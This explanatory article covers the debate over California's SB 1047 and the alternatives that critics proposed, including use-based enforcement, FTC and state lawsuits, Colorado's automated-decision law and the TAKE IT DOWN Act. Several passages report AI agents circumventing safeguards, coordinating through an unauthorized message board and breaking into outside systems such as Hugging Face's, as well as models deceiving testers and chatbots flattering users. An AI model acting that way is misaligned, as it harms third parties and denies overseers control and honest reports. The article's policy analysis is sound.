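# Alternatives to Frontier AI Safety Bills Proposed by Their Critics

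## What were critics of frontier AI safety bills objecting to?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually identify these models by the computing power or money used to train them. Since 2024, American legislators have proposed laws that would require developers of frontier models to take safety measures before release. Most opponents of these bills accepted some law on AI and proposed other policies: enforcing existing law against people who misuse AI, new laws on specific harms such as deepfakes, liability after harm occurs, public funding for testing, disclosure rules, private auditing, stronger defenses across society, and a single federal rule in place of many state ones.

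Whether any of these alternatives could replace the bills depends on what the bills would have done. The bill that most shaped the debate was California's SB 1047, written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The two houses of the legislature passed the final version on August 28 and 29, 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

### What SB 1047 would have required

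The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing power for that training cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. If another company fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on new data) using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million, the result counted as a new covered model and that company took on the developer's duties. For lesser changes the original developer remained responsible, because its duties extended to "covered model derivatives", which included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The list of derivatives was imperfectly drafted and, read literally, left out copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although the developer's testing still had to address fine-tuning of any size. From 2027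 a state agency could change the computing thresholds with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but not the dollar figures, which rose only with inflation.

The duties covered only "critical harm". This included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. Harm on the same scale counted if a model caused it while acting with little human oversight and doing what would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find in other public sources. This exclusion brought into the bill the idea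 of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools.

Before training began, the developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, be able to promptly shut down the training and every copy under its control, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe the tests for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards, and the conditions for a shutdown in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the Attorney General the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records that would let a third party repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or use one for much beyond training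 and evaluation. After release, it had to undergo an independent audit every year from 2026, produce a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and report to the Attorney General within 72 hours of any incident, such as the theft of a model, that raised the risk of critical harm.

The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", a standard courts already apply in negligence cases, but not to prove a model safe. A court would consider the quality of the company's protocol, whether the company had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of comparable models, and how rigorously the company had investigated the risks. No official had to approve a model. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig emphasised this when they supported the bill. In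 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), they told the governor that the bill had no licensing regime and called it the bare minimum.

The Attorney General would enforce the bill and could seek damages, injunctions and civil penalties. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the threshold. But the developer owed a penalty only if the violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic, one of the developers the bill would have covered, had asked for a limit of this kind. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) describes the change as ruling out any suit until critical harm had occurred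 or was imminent, and concludes that it significantly weakened the bill. The text the California Legislature passed is somewhat stronger than that description, because the condition applies to civil penalties but not to injunctions.

SB 1047 is the standard example of a pre-deployment safety statute, a law that requires a developer to assess and reduce a model's risks before releasing it and penalizes failure to do so even if no harm has occurred. The final version of the bill only narrowly met this definition, because it allowed penalties without harm only when there was an imminent threat. Lawyers call rules that apply before harm occurs, such as speed limits, *ex ante*, and rules that apply afterward, such as liability for damages from a crash, *ex post*. SB 1047 imposed ex ante duties, but its penalties would mostly have applied ex post.

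### The objections, and how well they fitted the bill

Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded Google Brain, objected that the bill regulated AI technology instead of its applications. In *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), Ng defined a technology as a tool with many possible uses and an application as a specific product that someone builds with it. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender, dialysis machine or guided bomb that contains one is an application. Legislators can judge whether a blender is safe and can ban certain munitions, but inspecting the motor will not help them do either. A law that made motor manufacturers liable for bombs would leave the world without blenders or dialysis machines. This reasoning leads to use-based regulation, which governs what someone does with an AI system rather than how a developer built the model. In TIME, Ng later cited a US Senate bill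 against nonconsensual deepfake pornography and federal action against fake product reviews as examples.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) wrote to Wiener that federal statutes already criminalize weapons of mass destruction, bioweapons and large cyberattacks, and that American regulation of technology has typically begun when a product reaches consumers. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) argued in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm* that no developer, especially a beginner, can predict every use of a model.

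The motor is a good comparison for fake reviews, where the harm lies in what the user does and investigators can follow it up afterwards. It fits the harms listed in SB 1047 less well. A motor contributes little to a guided bomb, whose designer already knows how to build one, whereas the fear is that frontier models supply expertise an attacker lacks. Ng also conceded that nobody knows how to stop people from adapting a model to harmful ends, since users can remove the safeguards from open models and trick their way past those of closed ones. He took this to show that the bill demanded the impossible, but it can equally be a reason to regulate at release, the last moment at which anyone has much control. According to Kohler's (2024) summary of the debate for the Carnegie Endowment, *All Eyes on Sacramento*, Bengio made a similar argument about open models, whose harms may be irreversible.

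Some of these critics also overstated what the bill required. A coalition letter on an early draft, which the R Street Institute published, warned that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. Similar claims continued after the draft required only "reasonable assurance" and expressly said that this did not mean certainty. As Brookings pointed out, the legislature then replaced that phrase with "reasonable care", which has hundreds of years of precedent and probably requires less. Li wrote that the bill held the original developer liable for misuse by others, but under the final text a developer was liable for breaching its own duties, and a user's crime did not by itself establish a breach.

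Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, raised a more difficult objection. In a letter to Wiener dated August 7, 2024, she argued that the science of AI safety was in its infancy (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She said there were no standardized tests that a developer could use to determine with confidence whether a system might cause critical harm, and that the federal guidance the bill referred to did not exist either. She thought the evidence for mass-casualty risks was thin, while discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes were already hurting people. Wiener answered that other California bills dealt with those harms, and that a legislature that waited for complete standards would never act.

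Lofgren was wrong about one detail of the bill as passed. It told developers to "consider" outside guidance but did not require them to follow it, so the lack of a standard would not have put anyone in breach. Her main point still holds. Courts judge reasonable care partly by what others in the same position do, so if the whole industry tests badly, a bad test may count as reasonable. The industry lacked evaluation capacity, meaning the staff, computing power, access and scientific methods needed to measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The same shortage would limit any policy that depends on knowing what a model can do, including several that critics preferred.

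People working with the same uncertain science disagreed about when to regulate, sometimes within one company. In June 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such regulation would be premature and that an industry consensus on safety policies should come first (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). By September, the company had won some of its amendments and given the bill measured support. Kohler reports that the company's work with biodefense and cyber experts pointed to a potential for serious misuse in perhaps one to three years.

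The most confused dispute was over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so that the developer cannot control later use. Li predicted that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate the community that builds on such models and deprive students of them, and Lofgren doubted that any entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off. In June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) had already assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would contain no such switch. But the bill was carelessly worded, because an amendment of June 20 limited the shutdown duty to the developer's control for *derivatives* and not for "a covered model", as a16z reasonably pointed out. The last amendments added the missing limit, so this objection no longer had a basis when the bill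 passed.

Another worry about open weights remained, which was that the bill would have discouraged some open releases, as its supporters intended. Developers cannot recall a model's weights once they publish them, and Brookings notes that committed individuals could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the day in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might well find it unreasonable to release a dangerous model under those conditions. Lofgren could cite a July 2024 federal report that advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them for the time being. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, approved of making developers more accountable but told Goldman that the bill was based on a misunderstanding of who trains such models, since they may be trained not only by large firms but also by public bodies, philanthropies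 and coalitions of researchers.

The startup incubator Y Combinator organized a letter claiming that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Wiener called this "categorically false". He was right, because the drafts of that period required statements under penalty of perjury, and perjury means knowingly stating a falsehood. In its letter, a16z objected more carefully that officers would have to swear to judgments about uncertain risks, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger imaginable, which would make the statements useless. The legislature dropped the perjury clause in August.

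In its letter, a16z was less careful about whom the bill covered. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law, though the definition of "developer" excluded people who made minor changes. It was right that the draft set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but the draft did set a minimum amount of computing, and a16z itself could name only three existing models that had passed it. The August amendments then added the $10 million floor, which even Ng counted as an improvement. A better argument in the letter was that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold would catch more companies over time. The $100 million floor was meant to prevent this, since the price of a given amount of computing falls.

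The bill's sponsors also simplified what it did. According to Goldman, Senator Scott Wiener maintained that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety work "and if a catastrophe then occurs", but under both the June draft and the final one, an imminent threat would have been enough. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from his office, called the bill a light-touch measure that wrote into law what the largest companies had already promised. It did not address the difference between a promise and a duty that the state can enforce in court.

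OpenAI objected to states, rather than the federal government, regulating frontier AI safety. In its letter of August 21, OpenAI (2024) endorsed the aim of safe frontier models and found little fault with the bill's specific duties. It argued that weapons of mass destruction are a matter of national security, that the relevant expertise is in federal agencies, and that states competing for the same few specialists would spread them thinner. It accepted that states could legislate on hiring bias and deepfakes. The a16z letter added a constitutional objection, that California would burden interstate commerce out of proportion to any local benefit. Wiener responded that he would welcome a strong federal law that preempted (displaced) his own. No such law existed in 2024, so OpenAI's position was sound in principle but of little practical use until Congress acted. The same argument has returned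 with the federal bills of 2026.

### The veto

Newsom's reasons overlapped only partly with these. In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's thresholds. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and pointed to the work of the US AI Safety Institute, the federal testing office since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

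Newsom thought the problem was real and that California, not only Washington, should address it. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He cited more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that he had signed that month. Fortune (2024) reported that he also asked a group of researchers led by Li to work out guardrails for future legislation. Disclosure laws followed in California and elsewhere.

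The veto message is hard to turn into a single policy because its concern about small models calls for a wider law, while its concern about basic functions calls for a narrower one. Testing for capability instead of size might address both, but it would require evaluation methods that Lofgren said did not exist. In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill for going both too far and not far enough, and had offered none of this advice while the bill could still be amended. Lofgren welcomed the veto and repeated, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), that the issue belonged at the federal level, which Newsom had not said.

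### A different rule, or none

The opponents of SB 1047 were allies for one summer, and they wanted different things. Newsom, OpenAI and Jernite accepted that frontier developers should answer to some safety rule and disputed its basis, its level or its wording. Lofgren was close to them. She backed the bill's protections for whistleblowers and its plan for a public computing cluster, and favored governance of "demonstrable risks". (There were also critics who thought the amended bill too weak to be worth much.)

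Others wanted no safety rule for model developers at all. The trade group NetChoice (2024) called the harms "entirely theoretical" and said that legislation should hold bad actors directly responsible. Daniel Jeffries, who runs an AI startup, told Goldman that practical laws would address use cases such as autonomous weapons, or cloning a mother's voice to swindle her child. Perault (2025) of a16z made this position a general principle for the next round of state bills in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. Eight members of Congress from California also asked for rules on uses already causing harm, such as deepfakes in election advertisements, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Li is difficult to place because she called legislation critical and offered to help write it, but she mostly described public investment and support for open source.

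The division affects how people judge an alternative. Those who share the aim of SB 1047 will ask whether the alternative reduces catastrophic risk at least as well as the bill, while those who think the risk imaginary will favor an alternative that lets developers build and release what they like. Coverage and enforceability can be checked without settling that disagreement. Coverage is the set of actors, models and harms that a policy reaches. Enforceability is whether an identified body can detect a breach, prove it and impose a penalty large enough to change behavior. SB 1047 had narrow coverage, reaching only a handful of companies and the gravest harms. Its enforceability was mixed. It named an enforcer and gave that enforcer documents to work from, but most of the penalties would have come late.

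Four cases make a fair test of any policy in this field.

- A user commits mass fraud with the help of AI.
- A chatbot harms a teenager.
- Someone seeks help from an open-weight model to make a biological weapon.
- A developer's own AI agent breaks into outside systems during testing.

The last of these would have sounded far-fetched to many of the people who argued over SB 1047 in 2024. Two years later, Senator Scott Wiener and two legislators from other states responded, in his office's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, to reports that OpenAI's agents had circumvented their safeguards, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and compromised Hugging Face's systems.

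## Can existing law deal with harmful uses of AI?

The simplest alternative to a frontier AI safety bill is to leave model development alone and enforce the laws that already forbid harmful conduct. Fraud is illegal whether the swindler uses a forged letter or a chatbot, and an employer may not reject people because of their race, even if software sorts the applications. The reasoning for this position came from Andrew Ng's distinction between a technology and its applications. Andreessen Horowitz then turned it into a program for legislators, first in the January 2025 essay by Perault and later, in more detail, in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*.

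### The case for regulating use

Perault argued that governments have long regulated how people use technology rather than how engineers make it. A person who kills with a hammer is guilty of murder, for example, but legislatures do not respond by regulating how hammers are made. Similarly, he said, as the internet grew, lawmakers put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email but held people accountable for using them to break the law. He added that a rule about training does not directly protect anyone. Someone who uses a model to commit fraud or share intimate pictures without consent is liable with or without such a rule, while a startup has to pay for compliance from a much smaller budget than its established rivals have.

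In the roadmap, a16z called on Congress to confirm that criminal codes, civil rights statutes, consumer protection law and antitrust law apply to AI. The Justice Department and other enforcement agencies would describe how these laws work in cases involving AI, identify gaps and recommend narrow fixes. Congress would pass new law only where the evidence showed a gap and a marginal risk. It would also give the agencies the budget, staff and technical expertise to bring cases. Defendants would keep their usual defenses, and in negligence cases judges would consider whether a company had taken good-faith precautions by the standards of its industry and size.

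This plan has two advantages over SB 1047. It has no size threshold, so it covers fraud committed with a small model and avoids Newsom's worry about small, specialized models. It also depends much less on the ability to evaluate models, because a prosecutor has to prove what a defendant did, not what a model might be able to do.

In December 2024, the bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence recommended that existing regulators deal with AI in their own sectors and that Congress legislate step by step. The Food and Drug Administration would handle AI in medical devices, for example, and financial regulators would handle AI in lending. This approach is attractive because regulators already know their sectors. A bank examiner, for instance, knows what a bad loan decision looks like. But a general-purpose model belongs to no sector until someone puts it to use, so no regulator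 would be clearly responsible for the model itself.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because American regulators approve drugs before anyone may sell them, certify aircraft designs, and set standards for how manufacturers build cars. Hammers are exempt from such rules because their dangers are limited and familiar. Internet protocols are also a poor comparison, since a protocol is a published standard that no single company operates, whereas the developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, can see what people ask of it, and can refuse requests. These precedents don't establish whether AI is more like a hammer or a drug, so the case for regulating use has to rest on whether enforcement against users works.

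By the time of the roadmap, a16z itself no longer relied only on rules about how AI is used. It also proposed that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, including the ability to evade human control, and that developers of the more powerful base models publish a short list of facts about those models.

### One fraud, from complaint to remedy

Suppose a swindler clones a mother's voice and phones her son to say she needs $8,000 at once, and he pays. Several agencies could take up his complaint. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive commercial practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. The FTC brings civil cases, mostly against businesses, so a lone swindler is more likely to face state or federal prosecutors.

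Investigators first have to find out who made the call. They need telephone records, bank records and, if the swindler used a commercial voice-cloning service, that company's account data and logs. Prosecutors can get these with subpoenas and search warrants. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) describes as a way to gather evidence ahead of possible litigation. The work takes people who can trace payments and who know what records an AI company keeps. If the swindler ran an open-weight model on a home computer, no company has any logs, and tracing the money is the best remaining way to identify the caller.

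To win a civil deception case, the FTC must show that the defendant misled people about something that mattered to their decision, but it need not prove intent. Prosecutors charging wire fraud must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant intended to defraud. Neither the FTC nor prosecutors have to establish how the voice was made, which is the main strength of relying on existing law. AI may still complicate the trial, because the defense may dispute whether a recording is genuine or blame an autonomous agent for something its user never requested. a16z accepted that prosecutors and judges may need outside technical help to recognize such cases.

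How much a victim gets back often depends on where the swindler is. A court can send a swindler in Ohio to prison and order repayment, but if the caller is abroad, an American judgment is worth little unless another government cooperates. The FTC can also recover money only in some cases. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's practice of going straight to federal court for refunds under its general power to seek injunctions. The agency can still seek refunds by other routes, most easily when a defendant has broken a specific FTC rule. The impersonation rule it adopted in 2024 covered people who pose as a business or a government body, but not those who pose as a private individual, such as a victim's relative.

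The law covers this crime, but punishing it takes a lot of skilled work. Perault acknowledged that prosecuting harms "might require allocating resources", such as technical training for prosecutors and better information sharing between agencies. He treated this as a supplement to a plan that mostly needed no new law, but it is more central than that, because a ban will not deter people who know that nobody has the staff to enforce it.

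### Ten thousand frauds in a day

The policy researcher Dean Ball shares much of a16z's distrust of regulators, and thought a central government AI regulator would be slow and open to lobbying. But his proposal for private oversight of developers, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), also argued that policing use is not enough. Ball imagined AI agents that carry out 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under a purely use-based regime, law enforcement would have to respond to each fraud, and the developer whose model made them possible might face no consequences.

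If one person runs all 10,000 frauds, prosecutors can charge them as a single scheme in one case. Enforcement is harder if thousands of people each run a few, many of them from abroad and for sums too small to interest a prosecutor. If an investigator could close 20 such cases a year, one day's 10,000 frauds would keep 500 investigators busy for a year. AI reduces the cost of attempting a fraud by more than it reduces the cost of proving one, and attempts keep getting cheaper. Ball expected any expensive capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year.

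A developer can act on all of these frauds at once by closing accounts, watching for patterns across users or training the model to refuse. A single change to a hosted model protects everyone its users might target. Ball thought it unjust as well as inefficient to leave the whole burden to the police and the taxpayer. He also argued, in a point that bears directly on Perault's concession, that the state can keep track of frontier developers without a massive increase in its own capacity because there are only a few of them. If enforcement staff are scarce, the state has reason to supervise some developers as well as pursue many users.

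Ball expected enforcement after the fact to remain the main way of policing illegal conduct, and he did not want to burden developers through ordinary lawsuits for damages. He objected to use-based regulation as a complete policy, and that objection seems right, at least for crimes that AI makes easy to repeat.

Regulators have sometimes used existing law against the maker of a tool. In September 2024 the FTC accused Rytr, a company that sold an AI writing assistant, of giving its customers the means to deceive consumers, because one feature produced detailed reviews that were not based on anything the customer had entered. Rytr accepted an order to stop offering that feature. The FTC had used consumer protection law as Ball wanted, taking one action against a supplier instead of thousands against people who posted fake reviews. But two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew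 Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025. In December 2025 the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened AI innovation. The use of this legal theory therefore depends on who runs the agency, which makes it an unreliable substitute for a statutory duty.

### Colorado's AI Act and the burden on deployers

Laws that regulate the use of AI are often quite different from what a16z proposed. Ball complained that many of them require companies to complete procedures before any harm occurs, on top of their existing duties. His American example was Colorado's AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, which became law in May 2024.

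The act regulated the use of AI in important decisions rather than the power of models. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) explained that the act required deployers, the businesses and other bodies that use an AI system, to take steps against algorithmic discrimination. Business groups disliked its broad requirements for risk management and impact assessments, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Ball thought this kind of paperwork puts off the real question of what responsible use looks like in a particular setting. He preferred that regulators write objective, quantitative standards for the industries they oversee.

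The act, due to take effect on June 30, 2026, was repealed before anyone had to comply with it. Elon Musk's company xAI filed suit against it in April (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*), and a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on April 27. In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

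Colorado's law applies to "automated decision-making technology", which the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) defines as technology that processes personal data and computes outputs such as predictions, rankings or scores. It imposes duties when the technology is used for a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan, a home or medical care. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news summary by 葉 (2026), lists the main duties. Developers must tell deployers what a system is for, what its known limits are and what kinds of data it was trained on. Deployers must notify people before using it. After an adverse decision, deployers have 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language, and the person may correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the case. Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, violators get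 60 days to fix a violation, unless they broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Even this smaller law covers many organizations. Banks must show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan or an account (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs. The detailed rules were still in draft at a hearing on October 26, about two months before the law was to start. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise was not binding and asked for at least twelve months after the rules were final (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

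Unlike SB 1047, a law on use can cover any employer, landlord or clinic that buys a scoring tool, so regulating use is easier on small businesses only if the law imposes no duties in advance. a16z can fairly reply that it never asked for such duties and wanted the state to punish discrimination when it happens. Punishment after the fact works better for fraud than for discrimination. The son in the earlier example soon learns that someone has robbed him, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that software ranked her last, or why. She has no reason to complain if nobody tells her, and an investigator has little to examine if the employer kept no records. Enforcement after the fact therefore depends on some of the paperwork that Colorado's law requires.

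### What enforcers have done so far

The FTC's AI cases in 2025 were mostly about companies that exaggerated what their products could do. In February it finalized an order against DoNotPay, which paid $193,000 after advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product performed like one. In April it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate when, according to the FTC, independent testing found it was 53 percent accurate. Both were sound, traditional consumer cases, but they had little to do with the dangers that SB 1047 addressed.

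In the summer of 2026 the FTC began investigating frontier AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The news came out on September 30, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House (Ruberry 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On October 14 the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi reported that these asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. A spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands (Curi 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety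 probe*).

The FTC is responding to a series of incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in testing. It has no general authority over AI safety, so it has to apply the law on unfair or deceptive practices. A deception claim could succeed if a company told customers that its systems were safer than it knew them to be, which is presumably why the agency wants the marketing materials. An unfairness claim requires a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that outweighs any benefits of the practice. That is harder to show when the model was not yet on sale and the injury was to another company's website.

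The penalties are uncertain too. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), citing ABC, reports that an FTC investigation can lead to civil penalties. But the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first breach of the general ban. It usually has to obtain an order first, and can then seek a fine if the company violates it. Even so, Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could bring significant costs and force changes in the design of its models. An order requiring such changes would use consumer law to regulate AI development. As of late October, the FTC was still gathering evidence and had not brought a case against OpenAI or Anthropic.

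Broad laws also create a political difficulty, because they give enforcers wide choice about whom to pursue and on what theory. In the same filing, Anthropic told investors that it expected to remain under disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought that the FTC's focus on the company appeared to bear this out. Ferguson, who had thought the order against Rytr went too far, has echoed the view that companies should not release unsafe AI systems. Startups that want predictable rules may not prefer broad laws to a statute that lists the duties it imposes.

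State attorneys general have gone further than the FTC. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts, though they coordinated the filings and share the same lawyers. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that all eight except Arizona have Republican attorneys general. Hostility to AI companies is therefore not limited to Democrats, whose party wrote SB 1047.

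The eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of deception. They allege that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, while the product encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the states cite a wide range of conduct as part of a façade of safety, from the age rating OpenAI claimed for its app to an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. The states also accuse the company of making its models flattering and humanlike to keep people using them, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Montana's suit includes claims under state privacy law.

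OpenAI answered that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August.

State consumer protection laws commonly allow courts to order a company to change its conduct, repay customers and pay a penalty for each violation. These penalties can add up to a very large sum when a company has millions of users. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI*, the same approach won $942 million from Meta, but the states' litigation began in 2023 and did not settle until August 2026. All nine cases against OpenAI are still at an early stage, and if they take as long, OpenAI will have replaced the models in the complaints several times by the time they end.

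These suits show that states can use existing consumer law directly against the developer of a chatbot that harms a teenager. They also blur the line between use and development, because the states object to how OpenAI designed, tested and described ChatGPT, not to what its users did. If the states win, OpenAI will have to change how it designs, tests and describes its product.

A rule that punishes the user has nobody to punish when an agent breaks into outside systems during a developer's own tests, because no customer gave an instruction. Laws against hacking generally require that someone meant to gain access without permission, and perhaps nobody at the company did. The eight states cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident as further evidence that the company misled the public about safety. Bernard and Hendrix report that Iowa went further than the others and brought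 a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. That count will be an early test of whether general consumer law can govern what a developer does before release.

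## What have new laws against specific harms achieved?

If existing law leaves a gap, a legislature can fill it with a narrow law about one harm. Several critics of SB 1047 preferred this approach. In a letter released by the House Science Committee Democrats, Zoe Lofgren contrasted the bill's "hypothetical existential risks" with demonstrable ones such as deepfakes, discrimination and misinformation. *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047*, from the investor group Context Fund, argued that the bill used legal liability to solve a problem that still needed research. It suggested narrow bills requiring companies to add context to AI-generated content, such as watermarks and notices on political advertisements. Such a rule needs little science because anyone can check whether an advertisement has a notice.

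Newsom had already signed a package of such laws when he vetoed SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) gives the number signed in the previous 30 days as 17, but lists 18. Four deal with sexual images, including two that extend the child pornography statutes to AI-generated material. Three deal with election deepfakes. Others protect performers from contracts that sign away a digital copy of their voice, or stop health insurers from letting software override a doctor's decision.

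None of these laws required anyone to test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities or to put safeguards on it. Two of them placed duties on AI developers. AB 2013 requires them to publish information about their training data, and SB 942 requires them to mark AI-generated content and offer a tool for detecting it. The legislature later postponed SB 942 from January to August 2026, so there has been little time to judge whether labels work. SB 896 came closest to the subject of SB 1047, but it required the state's emergency office, rather than developers, to study threats to critical infrastructure. The technology industry had not offered the package as a compromise. Wiener told Lofgren that a number of the companies fighting SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the narrow bills then pending.

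### Sexual deepfakes

The most important narrow law so far is the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act. The Congressional Record shows that the Senate passed it without objection. The House passed it 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which are images that software has made or altered and that a reasonable person could not tell from authentic ones. If a forgery depicts an adult, prosecutors must also show that the person had not voluntarily exposed, in public or commercially, what the image shows, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years. If a forgery depicts a minor, prosecutors must instead show an intent to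 abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child or to arouse someone, and the maximum is three years. The act also makes it a crime to threaten to publish an image, but not to make one and keep it.

Since May 19, 2026, the act has also required websites and apps that mainly host users' posts to give victims a way to request removal. The victim signs a written request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. Congress made noncompliance equivalent to breaking a specific FTC rule, so here the agency can seek a fine for a first violation. JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026) puts the maximum at $53,088 per violation. Platforms have legal protection if they remove a lawful image in good faith, so a cautious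 company will remove anything doubtful.

Federal prosecutors won their first conviction under the criminal part of the Take It Down Act in April 2026, when James Strahler of Ohio pleaded guilty. Michigan Public's *Law enforcement is trying to combat abusive AI* (2026) reports that Strahler had used dozens of AI platforms and more than 100 web-based models to make over 700 images. 404 Media's *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* reports that he was sentenced to 15 years, partly for cyberstalking and obscene depictions of child abuse, which were already federal crimes. The two men whom prosecutors charged in May are a better test of the act. Offenhartz's *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online* (2026) reports that one had published at least 240 albums of fake pornography of politicians, musicians and singers, and that the other's targets included recent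 high school graduates.

In June the U.S. government seized two domains that hosted hundreds of thousands of fake images. According to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, Italian police had reported the site, American investigators gathered evidence and shared it with France under a cybercrime treaty, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice. So a narrow law can work across borders when other governments want to stop the same conduct.

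The Strahler case supports the argument for punishing users, because a refusal by any one developer will hardly slow down someone who can use 100 models.

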